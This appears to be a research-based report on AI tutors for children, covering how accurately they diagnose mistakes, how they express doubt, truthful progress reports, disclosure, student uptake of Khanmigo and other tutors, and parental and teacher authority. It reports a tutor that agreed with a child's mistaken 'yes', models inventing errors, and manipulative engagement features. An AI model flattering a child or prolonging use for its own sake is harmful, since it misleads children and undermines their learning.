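For example, our student might start by dividing everything by 3, which gives x + 7/3 = 22/3 and then x = 5. This method is valid, but a tutor with "subtract 7 first" in its notes might call it a mistake. One criterion for a good reply in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) is that it doesn't invent errors in correct solutions. The tutor should tell her that her method works. If her teacher wants the class to practise subtracting first, the tutor can ask her to try that too, and explain that it avoids the fractions.

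## Honesty about facts, progress and what the tutor is

A tutor that stands by its corrections can still get the mathematics wrong or mislead a child about something else. It must get facts and diagnoses right, express doubt when it has reason to, report progress truthfully, and be truthful about what it is and who can read the conversation. These four duties need separate tests because a tutor can do well on one and badly on another.

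### Reading the child's work

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports only five factual errors (0.1%) in the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted during the British classroom trial. But the researchers gave the model the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so it didn't have to work out what had gone wrong. The supervising tutors also looked for errors only among the drafts they had changed, so the count leaves out any errors in drafts they approved unchanged.

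Tutors do much worse when they have to find the mistake themselves. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026), 23 German children aged 9 to 13 built programs in Scratch, a visual programming language, while using a Gemini voice model that could see their screens. When a program contained an error, the tutor missed it in 61.5% of the relevant turns. In an earlier pilot, where a researcher described one planted error at a time, the tutor missed only 15.7%. It made central factual errors at similar rates, 17.0% with the children and 15.3% in the pilot.

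The children's replies were short, and the most common was "yes". In one exchange, a child said yes and the tutor agreed that the blocks were in the right place, although the screen showed that they weren't. The model dates from late 2025. Several turns could concern the same unresolved error, so the tutor didn't necessarily miss 61.5% of the children's mistakes.

Models have similar trouble with students' handwritten work. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, tested 11 models from 2025 on 2,030 images of real students' mathematics. On the same problem, every model was 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate in describing work with a mistake than correct work, so the students who most need help get the least accurate reading. Redrawing a sample of the images neatly didn't close the gap. The models seem biased towards describing correct work. In the four models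 the researchers examined more closely, 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions of faulty work matched what students with correct answers had done. For example, one student drew 12 squares where the right answer called for 9, and the model reported 9.

More recent tests suggest that models now detect most mistakes but don't always locate them. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), four commercial models recognised a mistake in 91.5% to 100% of cases but located it in only 72.5% to 78%, according to an automated judge. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), 13 models caught nearly all the errors planted in synthetic engineering solutions. Planted errors in tidy work are probably easier to find than children's own mistakes, so a supplier's results on synthetic work are weak evidence that its tutor will catch those mistakes.

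Saying why a student went wrong is harder still. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, gave three recent models 100 moments from real school mathematics tutoring. The models had to choose one of five causes or answer that there wasn't enough evidence. Human experts withheld a diagnosis in 21% of cases, and the models did so in 9% or 10%. When the models were wrong, they most often chose a gap in understanding. All three chose this for a student whose recording broke off while they were still dividing.

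The models also agreed with one another more than with the experts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other and 0.52 to 0.60 with the experts' final answers. Using one model to check another can therefore miss errors that both make. But the two experts scored only 0.59 with each other before they discussed their differences, so some of these cases are hard even for experts.

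Models are better at marking, where a mark scheme sets out what earns credit. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, tested models on 32,534 answers to mock versions of the exams that students in England take at 16. In mathematics, agreement with the examiners was 0.86 for the best model, and agreement between the examiners was 0.84. In English the figures were 0.75 and 0.65. All three researchers work for Medly AI, which sells exam preparation, but *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found similar consistency on Estonian essays. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found that agreement varied widely with the model, the prompt and the university. A school should therefore check a sample of its own students'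 work before relying on a model's marks.

To test a tutor's accuracy, a developer can collect a few hundred pieces of real work from children of the right age, including photographs and unfinished answers, and have two teachers agree on what is wrong with each. The developer should report separately how often the tutor missed, misdiagnosed and invented mistakes. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* also separates inventing part of the student's solution from inventing a detail of the problem.

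A single accuracy figure would not show how the reliability of a tutor's objections varies between students. Suppose a tutor objects to 95% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If a student gets 90% of her answers right, about a third of the tutor's objections to her work are mistaken, compared with only about one in thirty for a student who gets 40% right.

### Showing doubt

A tutor is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models how confident they were and graded them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 if it always states 70%, and a worse 0.27 if it always states 95%. The most accurate model wasn't the best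 calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guesses. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models usually state almost complete confidence whether they are right or wrong.

Developers should therefore base expressions of doubt on checks, not on how sure the model says it is. The wording also needs care, because *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities than people do to words of this kind. A few fixed phrases, each tied to a check, would be easier for a child to learn:

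| Result of the check | What the tutor writes |
|---|---|
| A calculator program confirms her answer | That's right. |
| The model solves the problem twice and gets different answers | This answer might be wrong. Put it back into the equation to check. |
| The photograph is unclear | The second line is hard to read. What does it say? |
| Her answer is wrong for no obvious reason | That isn't the answer yet. How did you get your first line? |

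Four-year-olds already trust a speaker who says "I know" over one who says "I think", as *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* notes. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) found that four- and five-year-olds preferred confident speakers, but that with age they increasingly sided with a hesitant speaker who had been right before. *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?* (Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) found that children of this age mostly take hesitancy to be about the claim being made, not what the speaker knows in general. A tutor can probably express doubt about one answer without losing a child's trust in the rest, though the children in these studies were listening to people, not software.

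A tutor that admits its mistakes may not lose much trust either. The university students in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) usually excused a tutor's errors, especially if it admitted and corrected them.

A general warning that the tutor can be wrong isn't enough. Jacobs and colleagues showed 23 children a video explaining this, but nine still said they trusted its answers to always be correct. A reviewer can test whether the tutor's wording matches its accuracy by collecting a few hundred uses of each phrase it uses to express confidence or doubt, then counting how often it was right. The tutor should almost never be wrong when it says "That's right", and errors should follow "This might be wrong" often enough to make the warning worth reading. A tutor that hedges everything also fails, because too many of its warnings come before correct answers.

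### Reporting progress truthfully

A supplier that needs good progress reports to win a renewal can get them without inventing any data. If it lowers the knowledge-tracing estimate that counts as mastery from 0.95 to 0.80, more students immediately count as having mastered a skill. With the same slip and guess rates as before, a student who has just reached the threshold has a 76% chance of getting the next step right, down from 87%. Counting answers that followed a hint has a similar effect. A supplier paid for usage is instead tempted to understate mastery so that children keep practising.

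The marking rule can matter even more. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) scored the same 2,250 conversations with simulated students in several ways. When only an exact match to the expected answer counted, 42.1% of the students solved a follow-up problem. When a model did the marking and accepted paraphrases and evidence of sound reasoning, the figure was 81.3%. Human markers' results were close to the higher figure, so a stricter rule isn't automatically more honest. It is dishonest to choose the rule after seeing the results, or to leave it unstated.

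The Department for Education expects suppliers not to exaggerate what their products achieve, but its standards include no guidance on how to report mastery. A good report gives facts that an adult can check, such as "solved four of five two-step equations without hints on Tuesday". The tutor should give the child the same facts in simpler words. If it tells her she is an algebra star but tells her teacher she is behind, it is misleading at least one of them.

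Reports also need an entry for "not enough evidence", because models tend to diagnose gaps in understanding too quickly. Cohn and colleagues interviewed a tutor who worried that treating students' slips as misunderstandings would lead them to think "I'm bad at math".

To test the reports, a school can pick 200 students whom the software has just marked as having mastered a skill and ask each to answer a new question without help. Someone other than the supplier should write the questions. If the estimates are sound, at least 87% of the students should answer correctly, and chance alone would rarely bring the result below 82%. If the school waits a few weeks before testing, the supplier should say in advance how much it expects students to forget.

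### Telling children what the tutor is and who can read the chat

In the Scratch study, 13 of the 23 children said the tutor talked like a real person, and one child asked it, "Do you have a father?" *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or certain health conditions, the figure was 50%. Children can feel this way while knowing that they are using a program, but they may still tell it things they wouldn't say in front of a teacher.

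Children should know who can read the conversation before they start. The English standards require products to log what students type and to alert staff to possible harm. They also refer to a data-protection code that requires services to tell children clearly about monitoring. A notice might read: "This is a computer program, not a person. It saves what you type, and your teacher can read it. If you seem to be in danger, it will alert an adult at school." The notice has to match how the school actually handles transcripts and alerts, and it should mention the supplier's staff if they have access.

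A week later, the school can ask the children whether the tutor is a person, whether it keeps what they type and who can read it. If many think their chats are private, the notice has failed. A tester should also ask the tutor "Are you real?" and "Will you keep this secret?" in the middle of a lesson and accept only truthful answers.

### England's rules on human-like tutors

Beyond disclosure, the department expects products not to imply that they have feelings, consciousness or an identity, and to avoid names, avatars and characters that might suggest a person. It also tells them to avoid phrases like "I think" and offers "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data" as an alternative. The exception is brief role play that has a teaching purpose and is clearly marked off from the rest of the lesson.

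Some evidence suggests that children benefit from a more social tutor. In the LearnLM trial, 19.5% of the human tutors' edits changed a draft's persona or tone. One tutor liked to greet returning students by name, though another thought the model's emojis seemed fake and that students could tell. The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted saw value in support with a clear purpose, particularly for anxious or isolated teenagers, but worried about systems that substitute for relationships.

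These professional judgements don't measure learning, and a tutor can be pleasant and still teach poorly. Seventeen of the 23 children found the Scratch tutor's voice friendly and patient, but only seven said that it had helped them understand an error. A tutor doesn't need to claim feelings to be believed. In *The Minds That Matter*, children from about seven and a half trusted a robot described as having a mind over one described as having feelings to answer factual questions.

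The rule that a tutor shouldn't imply it has feelings is the easiest to defend. Telling a child "I missed you yesterday" misleads them about the software and gives them a reason to feel guilty. The case against names and avatars is weaker, because a cartoon fox called Pip needn't deceive a child who knows that Pip is a program. That case depends on whether children become too attached to such characters, which is still uncertain.

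The ban on "I think" is the hardest to justify, because the phrase is an ordinary way to express doubt and the department's replacement would puzzle most seven-year-olds. The tutor could say "This might be wrong", which follows the rule and is clearer than both phrases.

A tutor can also be warm without pretending to be a person. For example, it can show attention to the child's work by saying, "Minus signs were tricky on Tuesday, and this problem has two." The department allows products to remember what is relevant to learning. Outside England, a funder could allow the tutor to have a name and a character but forbid it from claiming to have feelings, and could remove the character if children become confused about what the tutor is.

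### Withholding an answer without deceiving

When a student types "just tell me what x is" and the tutor asks her a question instead, it is withholding information but not deceiving her, because it isn't trying to give her a false belief. The tutor can say "You can see the full solution after you've tried a step," which tells her that there is a solution and how to get it. It would be deceiving her if it said "This one's tricky, so let's find out together" when it already had the solution in its prompt, or "this system can't show solutions" when the system can.

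One objection is that the child never agreed to this rule. That objection is about who has authority over her, and it applies equally to a textbook without answers at the back. She should still know what the rule is and that she can ask her teacher to change it.

A more serious objection is that a tutor can mislead without stating anything false. If it asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, students will learn that the question means their answer is wrong. A student who is later asked it after a right answer may then change that answer. The tutor should routinely ask students to check right answers too, and tell them that it does.

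A useful test of a teaching technique is whether it would still work if the child knew exactly what the tutor was doing. Openly refusing to give an answer would still work, but pretending not to know it works only while the child is fooled.

Deliberate mistakes pass this test when the tutor announces them, as in "One of these four lines is wrong. Which one?" If the tutor doesn't announce them, many children would probably learn them as fact, since only seven of the 23 children in the Scratch study said they had noticed the tutor's real mistakes. A supplier could also excuse any genuine error as deliberate. A better way to teach children to check everything is to say at the start that the lesson contains one wrong step, and to reveal it at the end if nobody has found it.

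A tutor can also play a classmate honestly. It might write, "Sam is a made-up student who turned 3x + 7 = 22 into 3x = 29. What would you tell Sam?" This seems to fit England's exception for role play, although the department's only example is language practice. Sam shouldn't act hurt if the child wants to stop. The tutor should drop the role if the child sincerely asks whether Sam is real. It should also drop the role if she teaches Sam a false rule, because she would take Sam's acceptance as confirmation that the rule is right.

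### Simplified truths

Teachers often tell six-year-olds that you can't take 5 from 3, and introduce negative numbers a few years later. Teaching young children always means leaving things out, but a tutor can simplify without stating a false rule such as "You can never take a bigger number from a smaller one", which a later teacher will have to undo. It can say instead that 3 − 5 has no answer with the counting numbers, which will still be true when the child is older. Hazra and colleagues list this kind of overgeneralisation as a tutoring risk.

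If a child asks about temperatures below zero, the tutor should tell her that there are numbers below zero and that she will learn to subtract with them later. A developer can find false rules before children do by asking teachers of older classes to read the tutor's explanations and mark anything their students would have to unlearn.

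## Getting students to use the tutor without prolonging use for its own sake

Even a well-trained, honest tutor can't teach a student who doesn't use it, and most students barely use these tools. In *Why Sal Khan’s AI revolution hasn’t happened yet, according to Sal Khan*, Barnum (2026) quotes Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, calling its tutor Khanmigo "a non-event" for many students. Khan compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help, which some will do but most won't.

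Getting students to use learning software was already a problem before chatbots. In 2022 Khan Academy reported a gain of 0.26 SD among students who used its mathematics practice software as recommended, for at least 30 minutes a week. Only 4.7% of the students in the study did so. In 2024 Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* drew attention to that figure and to similarly low ones for competing products. If the software caused the whole gain and the other students gained nothing, the average gain across all students would be about 0.01 SD. The 0.26 SD may itself be too high an estimate of the software's effect, because students who choose to practise more are probably more motivated to begin with.

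More recent figures are no better. Stanford University (2026) puts students' average use of such platforms at about six hours a year. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that only 249 of 8,036 young children in Utah at risk of falling behind in reading used Amira for the recommended time.

### The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what students do with an AI tutor over a long period. It reports a randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The students were behind in mathematics and already had daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, where the AI tutor, Khanmigo, was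 one click away. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but didn't supply answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

Assignment to Khan Academy raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 SD per school year over two years, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year alone. The two-year estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 0.13 SD. For that estimate, Oreopoulos and Low kept students who had left the remedial sessions because they had improved, since dropping them would have removed many of the students who gained most. In the second year, students in the Khan Academy grades were in the sessions 61% of the time on average. Scaling up the second-year effect accordingly implies a gain of 0.14 SD from a full year of active participation.

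The researchers also had records of every message that 563 of these students sent to Khanmigo in the second year. While 96% of the students tried it, the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake.

| Kind of message | Share of messages | Example (paraphrased by the researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | 6 x 8 |
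| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | Help me check my answer. |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | what is perpendicular? |
| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | idk |
| Off the subject | 9.3% | say a joke |

The bare answers are hard to interpret. They may show minimal effort, but a tutor that asks short questions should expect short replies.

### Practice or tutoring?

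The students assigned to Khan Academy got exercises matched to their level, a fixed routine for working through them and Khanmigo, all at once, so Oreopoulos and Low can't credit the gain to the AI. Isolating Khanmigo's effect would have required another group that used Khan Academy without it.

The other evidence suggests that most of the gain came from practice. Each hour on the platform raised scores by about 0.007 SD, similar to the 0.005 to 0.009 found in an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI. Among students with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills a week improved more, but those who chatted more did not, after adjusting for skills mastered. That comparison isn't randomised, and Khanmigo may have helped the students who engaged with it, but they did so too rarely for it to explain much of the average gain.

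In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasises the 0.14 SD gain. He points out that most of the comparison classes had rival software, so the trial measured what Khan Academy adds to products the district already used. That is fair, and it makes a small gain more impressive. But he describes 0.14 as the result for students who stayed in the sessions all year, as though the researchers had studied them separately. The researchers instead scaled up the average for everyone, assuming that students benefited only while attending. If students kept some benefit after leaving, 0.14 is too high. A funder buying for every eligible student should plan on 0.06 to 0.08 SD, which is still good value at about $15 per student per year.

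Khan blames the low use of Khanmigo on students' reluctance to ask for help and on an interface they had to open themselves. An accidental test during the trial counts against the second explanation. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students used it.

### The Stanford reading study

Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. Robinson and colleagues ran trials with 355 children in grades 1 to 5, in two districts where more than 80% of the children in the study were economically disadvantaged. The plan was at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Children who worked without a human helper averaged 2.2 minutes a week in the district with after-school sessions and 5.2 minutes in the district with school-day sessions. Around 40% of the after-school group and almost half of the school-day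 group never used the tutor. Those who did tended to be stronger students.

Those averages are low because children didn't use the tutor most weeks, not because they gave up after a few minutes. On average, they used it in only four or five weeks of studies that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. In the weeks when they did use it, they averaged 13 minutes in one district and 26 in the other. Robinson told Chalkbeat, in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, that the researchers don't know why children used it in so few weeks. Some children may have found the tutor dull, or teachers may have given them something else to do, perhaps something better.

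A school therefore needs to know both whether students open the software and whether they use the tutor once there. In the reading study, most weeks passed without a session, whereas in Tennessee students practised regularly but ignored the tutor. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the other.

### Does withholding answers drive students away?

Many of the Tennessee students tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer, and they largely stopped using it when it refused (Barshay, 2026, *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*). A tutor that withholds answers protects the student's practice, but it also removes the main reason many students open the chat.

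I find that account plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because no group had a version of Khanmigo that gave answers. Such a version would surely have been more popular. In the Turkish experiment, though, GPT Base would give answers, and students who used it did worse on the exam, so popularity alone isn't a worthwhile goal.

How much a class learns from a tutor depends on how often students use it and how much they learn each time. If students turn to a strict tutor after 17 of every 100 mistakes and learn something from one use in five, they learn from about three of those 100 mistakes. A tutor that explains the solution after two hints might teach something only one time in eight, but if students turned to it after 40 mistakes, they would learn from five. If a tutor gave the answer at once, students might use it after 80 mistakes and learn nothing.

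These numbers are made up, but they show why a tutor that never explains could be too strict, even if each of its conversations is excellent. They also support giving a full solution to a student who has tried and is still stuck. A developer could check this by randomly assigning students to a strict version or a more generous one, then comparing how much they use the tutor and how well they later score without help.

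### Getting students to open the software

Scheduling time for the tutor has the best evidence for getting students to use it. The Tennessee students averaged about 30 minutes of practice a week, while students who can choose whether to use such software often do almost none. Even so, students still attending the remedial sessions practised for only 38 minutes a week, out of more than two scheduled hours, because assemblies, tests and staff absences took the rest. The children in the reading study had scheduled time too. Someone in the school has to check each week which sessions actually took place.

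Teachers also affect how much students use a tutor. Education Next cites a Harvard study of DreamBox, another mathematics program, in which use depended more on what teachers and schools did than on what students preferred. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier research in which training teachers to organise practice on Khan Academy-style software raised both use and achievement. A teacher can set, say, ten problems on two skills by Friday, so that students have a reason to start and know when they have finished.

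Human encouragement has had smaller effects. In the reading study, Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned some children to work in groups of two to five with a helper. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle-school students in the other. They checked in with the children for about ten minutes, kept them working on the tutor for 15 minutes, and ended with a short reflection, but didn't teach reading. Having a helper added one minute of use a week in the first district and 4.4 minutes in the second, although the children had less time for the tutor in each session.

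Reading scores didn't improve, unsurprisingly, since the extra use was only about 22 minutes in one district and 98 minutes in the other over the whole study. The helpers also didn't increase the share of children who ever logged on. Robinson and colleagues note that earlier studies of hybrid tutoring, in which people support students as they use an AI tutor, generally found more use and more completed tasks. In those studies, the helpers worked remotely and students spent the whole session on the software.

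Encouragement may therefore work better where sessions already happen reliably. A school that would have to hire someone to encourage students should first consider whether that person could help them more by teaching them to read.

### Getting students to use the tutor's help

The most promising approach is for the tutor to step in after a mistake. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 6,000 middle-school students, also in Hamilton County. Students spent one class period on practice software the researchers had built. After a wrong answer, half of the students got a guided walkthrough from an AI tutor and the other half saw a worked solution. The researchers also required a randomly chosen half of the students to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

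The AI slowed students down, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, all the students took a short test without help. Among those who had been required to get three answers in a row right, the students with AI scored about 3 percentage points higher on the question most closely tied to their first exercise. That is nearly as much as practising the topic had added by itself, but the result is only marginally significant. Without AI, the three-in-a-row rule increased the share of students who got three in a row by 29 percentage points but did not improve their later scores. The rule seems to have been useful mainly because it gave students a reason to pay attention to the help.

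This was a single lesson that teachers introduced from a script. Students might accept interruptions for 50 minutes but resent them a few months into the school year. Khan Academy is now trying something similar on a large scale. Barshay reports that Khanmigo appears automatically when a student gets a problem wrong, and offers little more than a hint if she asks for help before trying. Khan explains in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that students no longer have to recognise that they need help and work out how to ask for it. The Tennessee trial ended before this redesign reached schools.

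Better help may also bring students back, though there is less evidence for that. In product tests between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy gave Khanmigo a summary of each student's recent right and wrong answers. Students then did 3.4% better on the next problem, which they solved without Khanmigo. The published results don't show whether students used Khanmigo more often.

It is also unclear whether voice would get more students to use a tutor. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that a tutor that speaks and listens might attract students who ignore a text chat. But Amira already listens to children read aloud, and few of the children in Utah used it enough. Voice also reduces privacy. Jacobson reports that after parents in New Mexico raised concerns about recordings of their children, the Las Cruces district disabled Amira's recording feature and said it would stop using the tutor.

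Rewards need the most care. Khan plans to let a problem that a student corrects with Khanmigo count towards a target of five right answers. Students would probably use Khanmigo more, but some would reach the target without being able to do the problems alone. It would be safer to reward the correction with a badge and still require five right answers without help.

Before adding rewards, developers should remove any penalties for seeking help. Education Next describes a class whose software counted watching an explanatory video as taking a hint and deducted points for it, and few students ever watched one.

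### Design that keeps students too long

So far, too little use has been a much more common problem than too much. But a developer under pressure to increase use may borrow the techniques that keep adults on their phones, such as daily streaks, constant notifications and a character who seems sad when the user leaves. Even when average use is only five minutes a week, a few children may be spending hours with the tutor.

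England's standards deal with this directly. The Department for Education expects products to:

- set default time limits and prompt students to take breaks
- end the session at a hard limit, which only a teacher or administrator can reset, and record the reason if a teacher overrides it
- respond as usual when a student tries to end a conversation, and not keep asking questions without a clear teaching purpose
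- show teachers how long each student uses the product
- offer only transparent, low-stakes rewards with an educational purpose, such as a completion badge

The department says tools mustn't tie rewards to academic achievement, social status or anything outside the task. A scheme like Khan's would be hard to defend in England if the credit counted towards a grade. The department also rules out social pressure, such as telling a student that her peers have already finished. Many tools in schools probably don't yet meet the new standards, according to Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026).

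The United States has no equivalent national rules, but the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, has written terms that school districts can add to their contracts. These ban companion-style chatbots designed to foster emotional attachment. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Microsoft and Anthropic have adopted them.

Hard limits make sense as a backstop. The department doesn't say how long they should be, but a limit of an hour a day would hardly affect the typical student and would protect the few who can't stop. Limits are clumsy for homework, because a student who reaches hers halfway through an equation at eight in the evening has no teacher to reset it. The tutor should warn her a few minutes before, let her finish the problem, and save her work. Limits also don't prevent students from wasting the time they are allowed, for example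 by chatting about pizza for twenty minutes.

### A test for features that increase use

Good features can usually be told from bad ones by what they do when the student has finished the work she came to do. A feature that then lets her leave may be helping her learn, but one that gives her a new reason to stay is probably there to raise the supplier's usage figures.

If a feature passes the simple question, the extra hours students spend because of it should still produce at least as much learning as ordinary practice would. To check this, the developer can give the feature to a random half of students and compare both groups' hours and their later unaided scores. A feature that adds ten minutes a week for 36 weeks adds six hours, so at 0.005 SD an hour, the low end of the range for Khan Academy, it should raise scores by 0.03 SD. Detecting a difference that small takes about 35,000 students,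 so only the largest suppliers can test features one at a time. The others can test several together, leaving out any that fail the simple question.

Streaks, reminders and a friendly persona can each pass or fail, depending on the details:

| Feature | Version that fails | Version that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Streak | Counts the days in a row she has opened the tutor, and returns to zero if she misses one | Counts the reviews she has completed when they were due, and never goes down |
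| Reminder | "Pip misses you!" every evening | "Two equations from last week are ready to try again", sent once, and only when work is due |
| Friendly persona | "Leaving already? One more puzzle?" | "That's saved. You've finished for today." |

An ordinary streak requires a student to use the tutor on Saturday even if she mastered the skill on Friday, and it punishes her for being ill. Regular practice helps people remember, but a streak that counts reviews instead of days keeps that benefit. It also avoids motivating students with the threat of loss, which England's standards prohibit.

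Reminders are easier to get right because a good one has a definite purpose. It names the work that is due, and the tutor stops sending it once the work is done. The tutor shouldn't send reminders to a student who has no work due, even if she hasn't opened it for three weeks.

A persona is harder to judge because it affects every message, not just the last one. England's standards restrict human-like characters. Elsewhere, a developer could compare a warm version of the tutor with a plain one and look at how students spend any extra time with the warm one. If they try again more often after mistakes and do better on the later test, the warmth is helping them learn. If they finish their last problem and stay to chat with the character, the developer should have it say goodbye sooner.

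## Dividing authority among students, teachers and parents

The adults around a child will sometimes disagree about how much help the tutor should give, when it should stop and who should read the conversation. The developer needs to settle in advance whose decision counts, because otherwise the model will have to guess.

### How a model ranks instructions

A language model receives its instructions as one long text, with labels that mark where each part came from. The companies that make the models train them to give some labels more weight than others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, last updated on 29 October 2026, calls this ranking the chain of command. It determines which instruction applies when two conflict. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within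 them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

*Claude's new constitution* names similar parties for Anthropic's model Claude: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but they can't turn it against users' basic interests.

Neither ranking includes a teacher or a parent. In a school tutor, the supplier is the developer and the student is the user, so the supplier has to collect the adults' settings through verified accounts, resolve conflicts in ordinary software, and put the result in the developer's part of the text. For example, the school might allow full solutions only after an attempt, while the teacher unlocks them for question 4 and a parent asks for them on every question. The software works out the rule for each question and gives the model only that rule. If a student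 then types "Mrs Patel says you can show the answers", the message is still labelled as the student's and shouldn't unlock anything.

Companies have also written rules for younger users. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17. These principles put safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals, and encourage teenagers to seek support offline. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A developer building for nine-year-olds needs stricter rules than these. Anthropic has separate guidelines for organisations that serve minors.

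A company's models don't always follow its published rules. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the October update, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Disputes between parents and teachers are often difficult cases, so a funder shouldn't expect the model's maker to have settled them.

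### What each person should control

A sensible rule is to give each decision to the person who answers for its consequences and knows most about it.

| Person | Should be able to set |
|---|---|
| Teacher | Topics and their order, teaching method, notation, when full solutions unlock |
| School | Subjects offered, time limits, who receives alerts, how long records last |
| Parent | Hours of use at home, when to stop for the night, information about the child's needs |
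| Student | Pace, choice of examples, a second explanation, when to take a break |

The teacher decides the order of the algebra lessons because she is responsible for the whole class, but that responsibility doesn't extend to a child's bedtime. ChatGPT for Teens already gives parents some control at home by letting them set quiet hours and choose when Study Mode, which guides students through problems, is on by default. OpenAI also says that educators should stay in control of AI in classrooms.

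Some settings should not be available to any adult. A teacher can leave a topic out, but she shouldn't be able to make the tutor teach a falsehood about it. A head teacher worried about the school's reputation shouldn't be able to stop the tutor from giving a child a helpline number, and a parent shouldn't be able to turn off alerts about abuse. Nobody should be able to make the tutor tell a child that a chat is private when it isn't. The supplier has to build in these limits where schools can't change them.

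### Best interests and evolving capacities

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child supports giving children more authority as they grow. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions about her, so they carry great weight, but other considerations count too. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' right and duty to guide their children in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". The older and more capable she is, the more of her own decisions she should make. Article 12 gives her a right to express her views and have adults take them seriously, and Article 16 protects her privacy. Britain has ratified the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so it doesn't bind American schools, though they can still use its ideas as a guide.

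One argument for giving parents more control is that they usually know their child best and will live with the results longest. They didn't choose the tutor, and the school that chose it and the company that sells it have their own interests. A parent may also notice something a busy teacher could miss, such as a child starting to ask the tutor for permission to stop working. In a statement that OpenAI quotes, the American Psychological Association says trusted adults should supervise young people's use of AI thoroughly and discuss it with them.

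The argument for more privacy is that children need some room to be wrong without being watched. A fifteen-year-old may not admit that she never understood fractions if her father reads every word. Some students would be in danger at home if a parent learned what they had asked about religion or sexuality. Close monitoring also leaves parents with much of the work of keeping children safe, and many don't have the time. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) accepts that this responsibility should not fall mainly on parents or young people.

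Much of this disagreement disappears if parents can inspect the tutor more closely than their child's work. Every parent should be able to try the tutor and see what it teaches, which rules it follows and what it reports. This exposes nothing a child has typed. How much parents see of their own child's work can then depend on the child's age. The parents of a seven-year-old might see all her exercises and the tutor's replies, while the parents of a fifteen-year-old might see only her progress and the time she spent. These ages are a matter of judgement, and a school may need to make exceptions for students who are more or less mature than their classmates.

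### A teacher's answer key is wrong

Suppose the answer key for 3x + 7 = 22 says x = 6, and our thirteen-year-old has answered 5. The teacher's authority over the lesson doesn't make 6 correct. The tutor should try both answers in 3x + 7, find that 5 gives 22 and 6 gives 25, and tell her that her answer works. It can add that the answer key has a different number and that her teacher will get a note about it. The teacher can then correct the key for everyone.

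Substitution settles this case, but many answers can't be checked so simply. Suppose the answer key is wrong on one problem in 200 and the model is wrong on one in 1,000. When the two disagree, the key is wrong about five times in six. That is enough reason for the tutor to hold back the mark and ask the teacher, but not to announce that she is wrong. GPT-4 solved only about half of the practice problems in the Turkish experiment, so it would have been wrong in nearly every disagreement.

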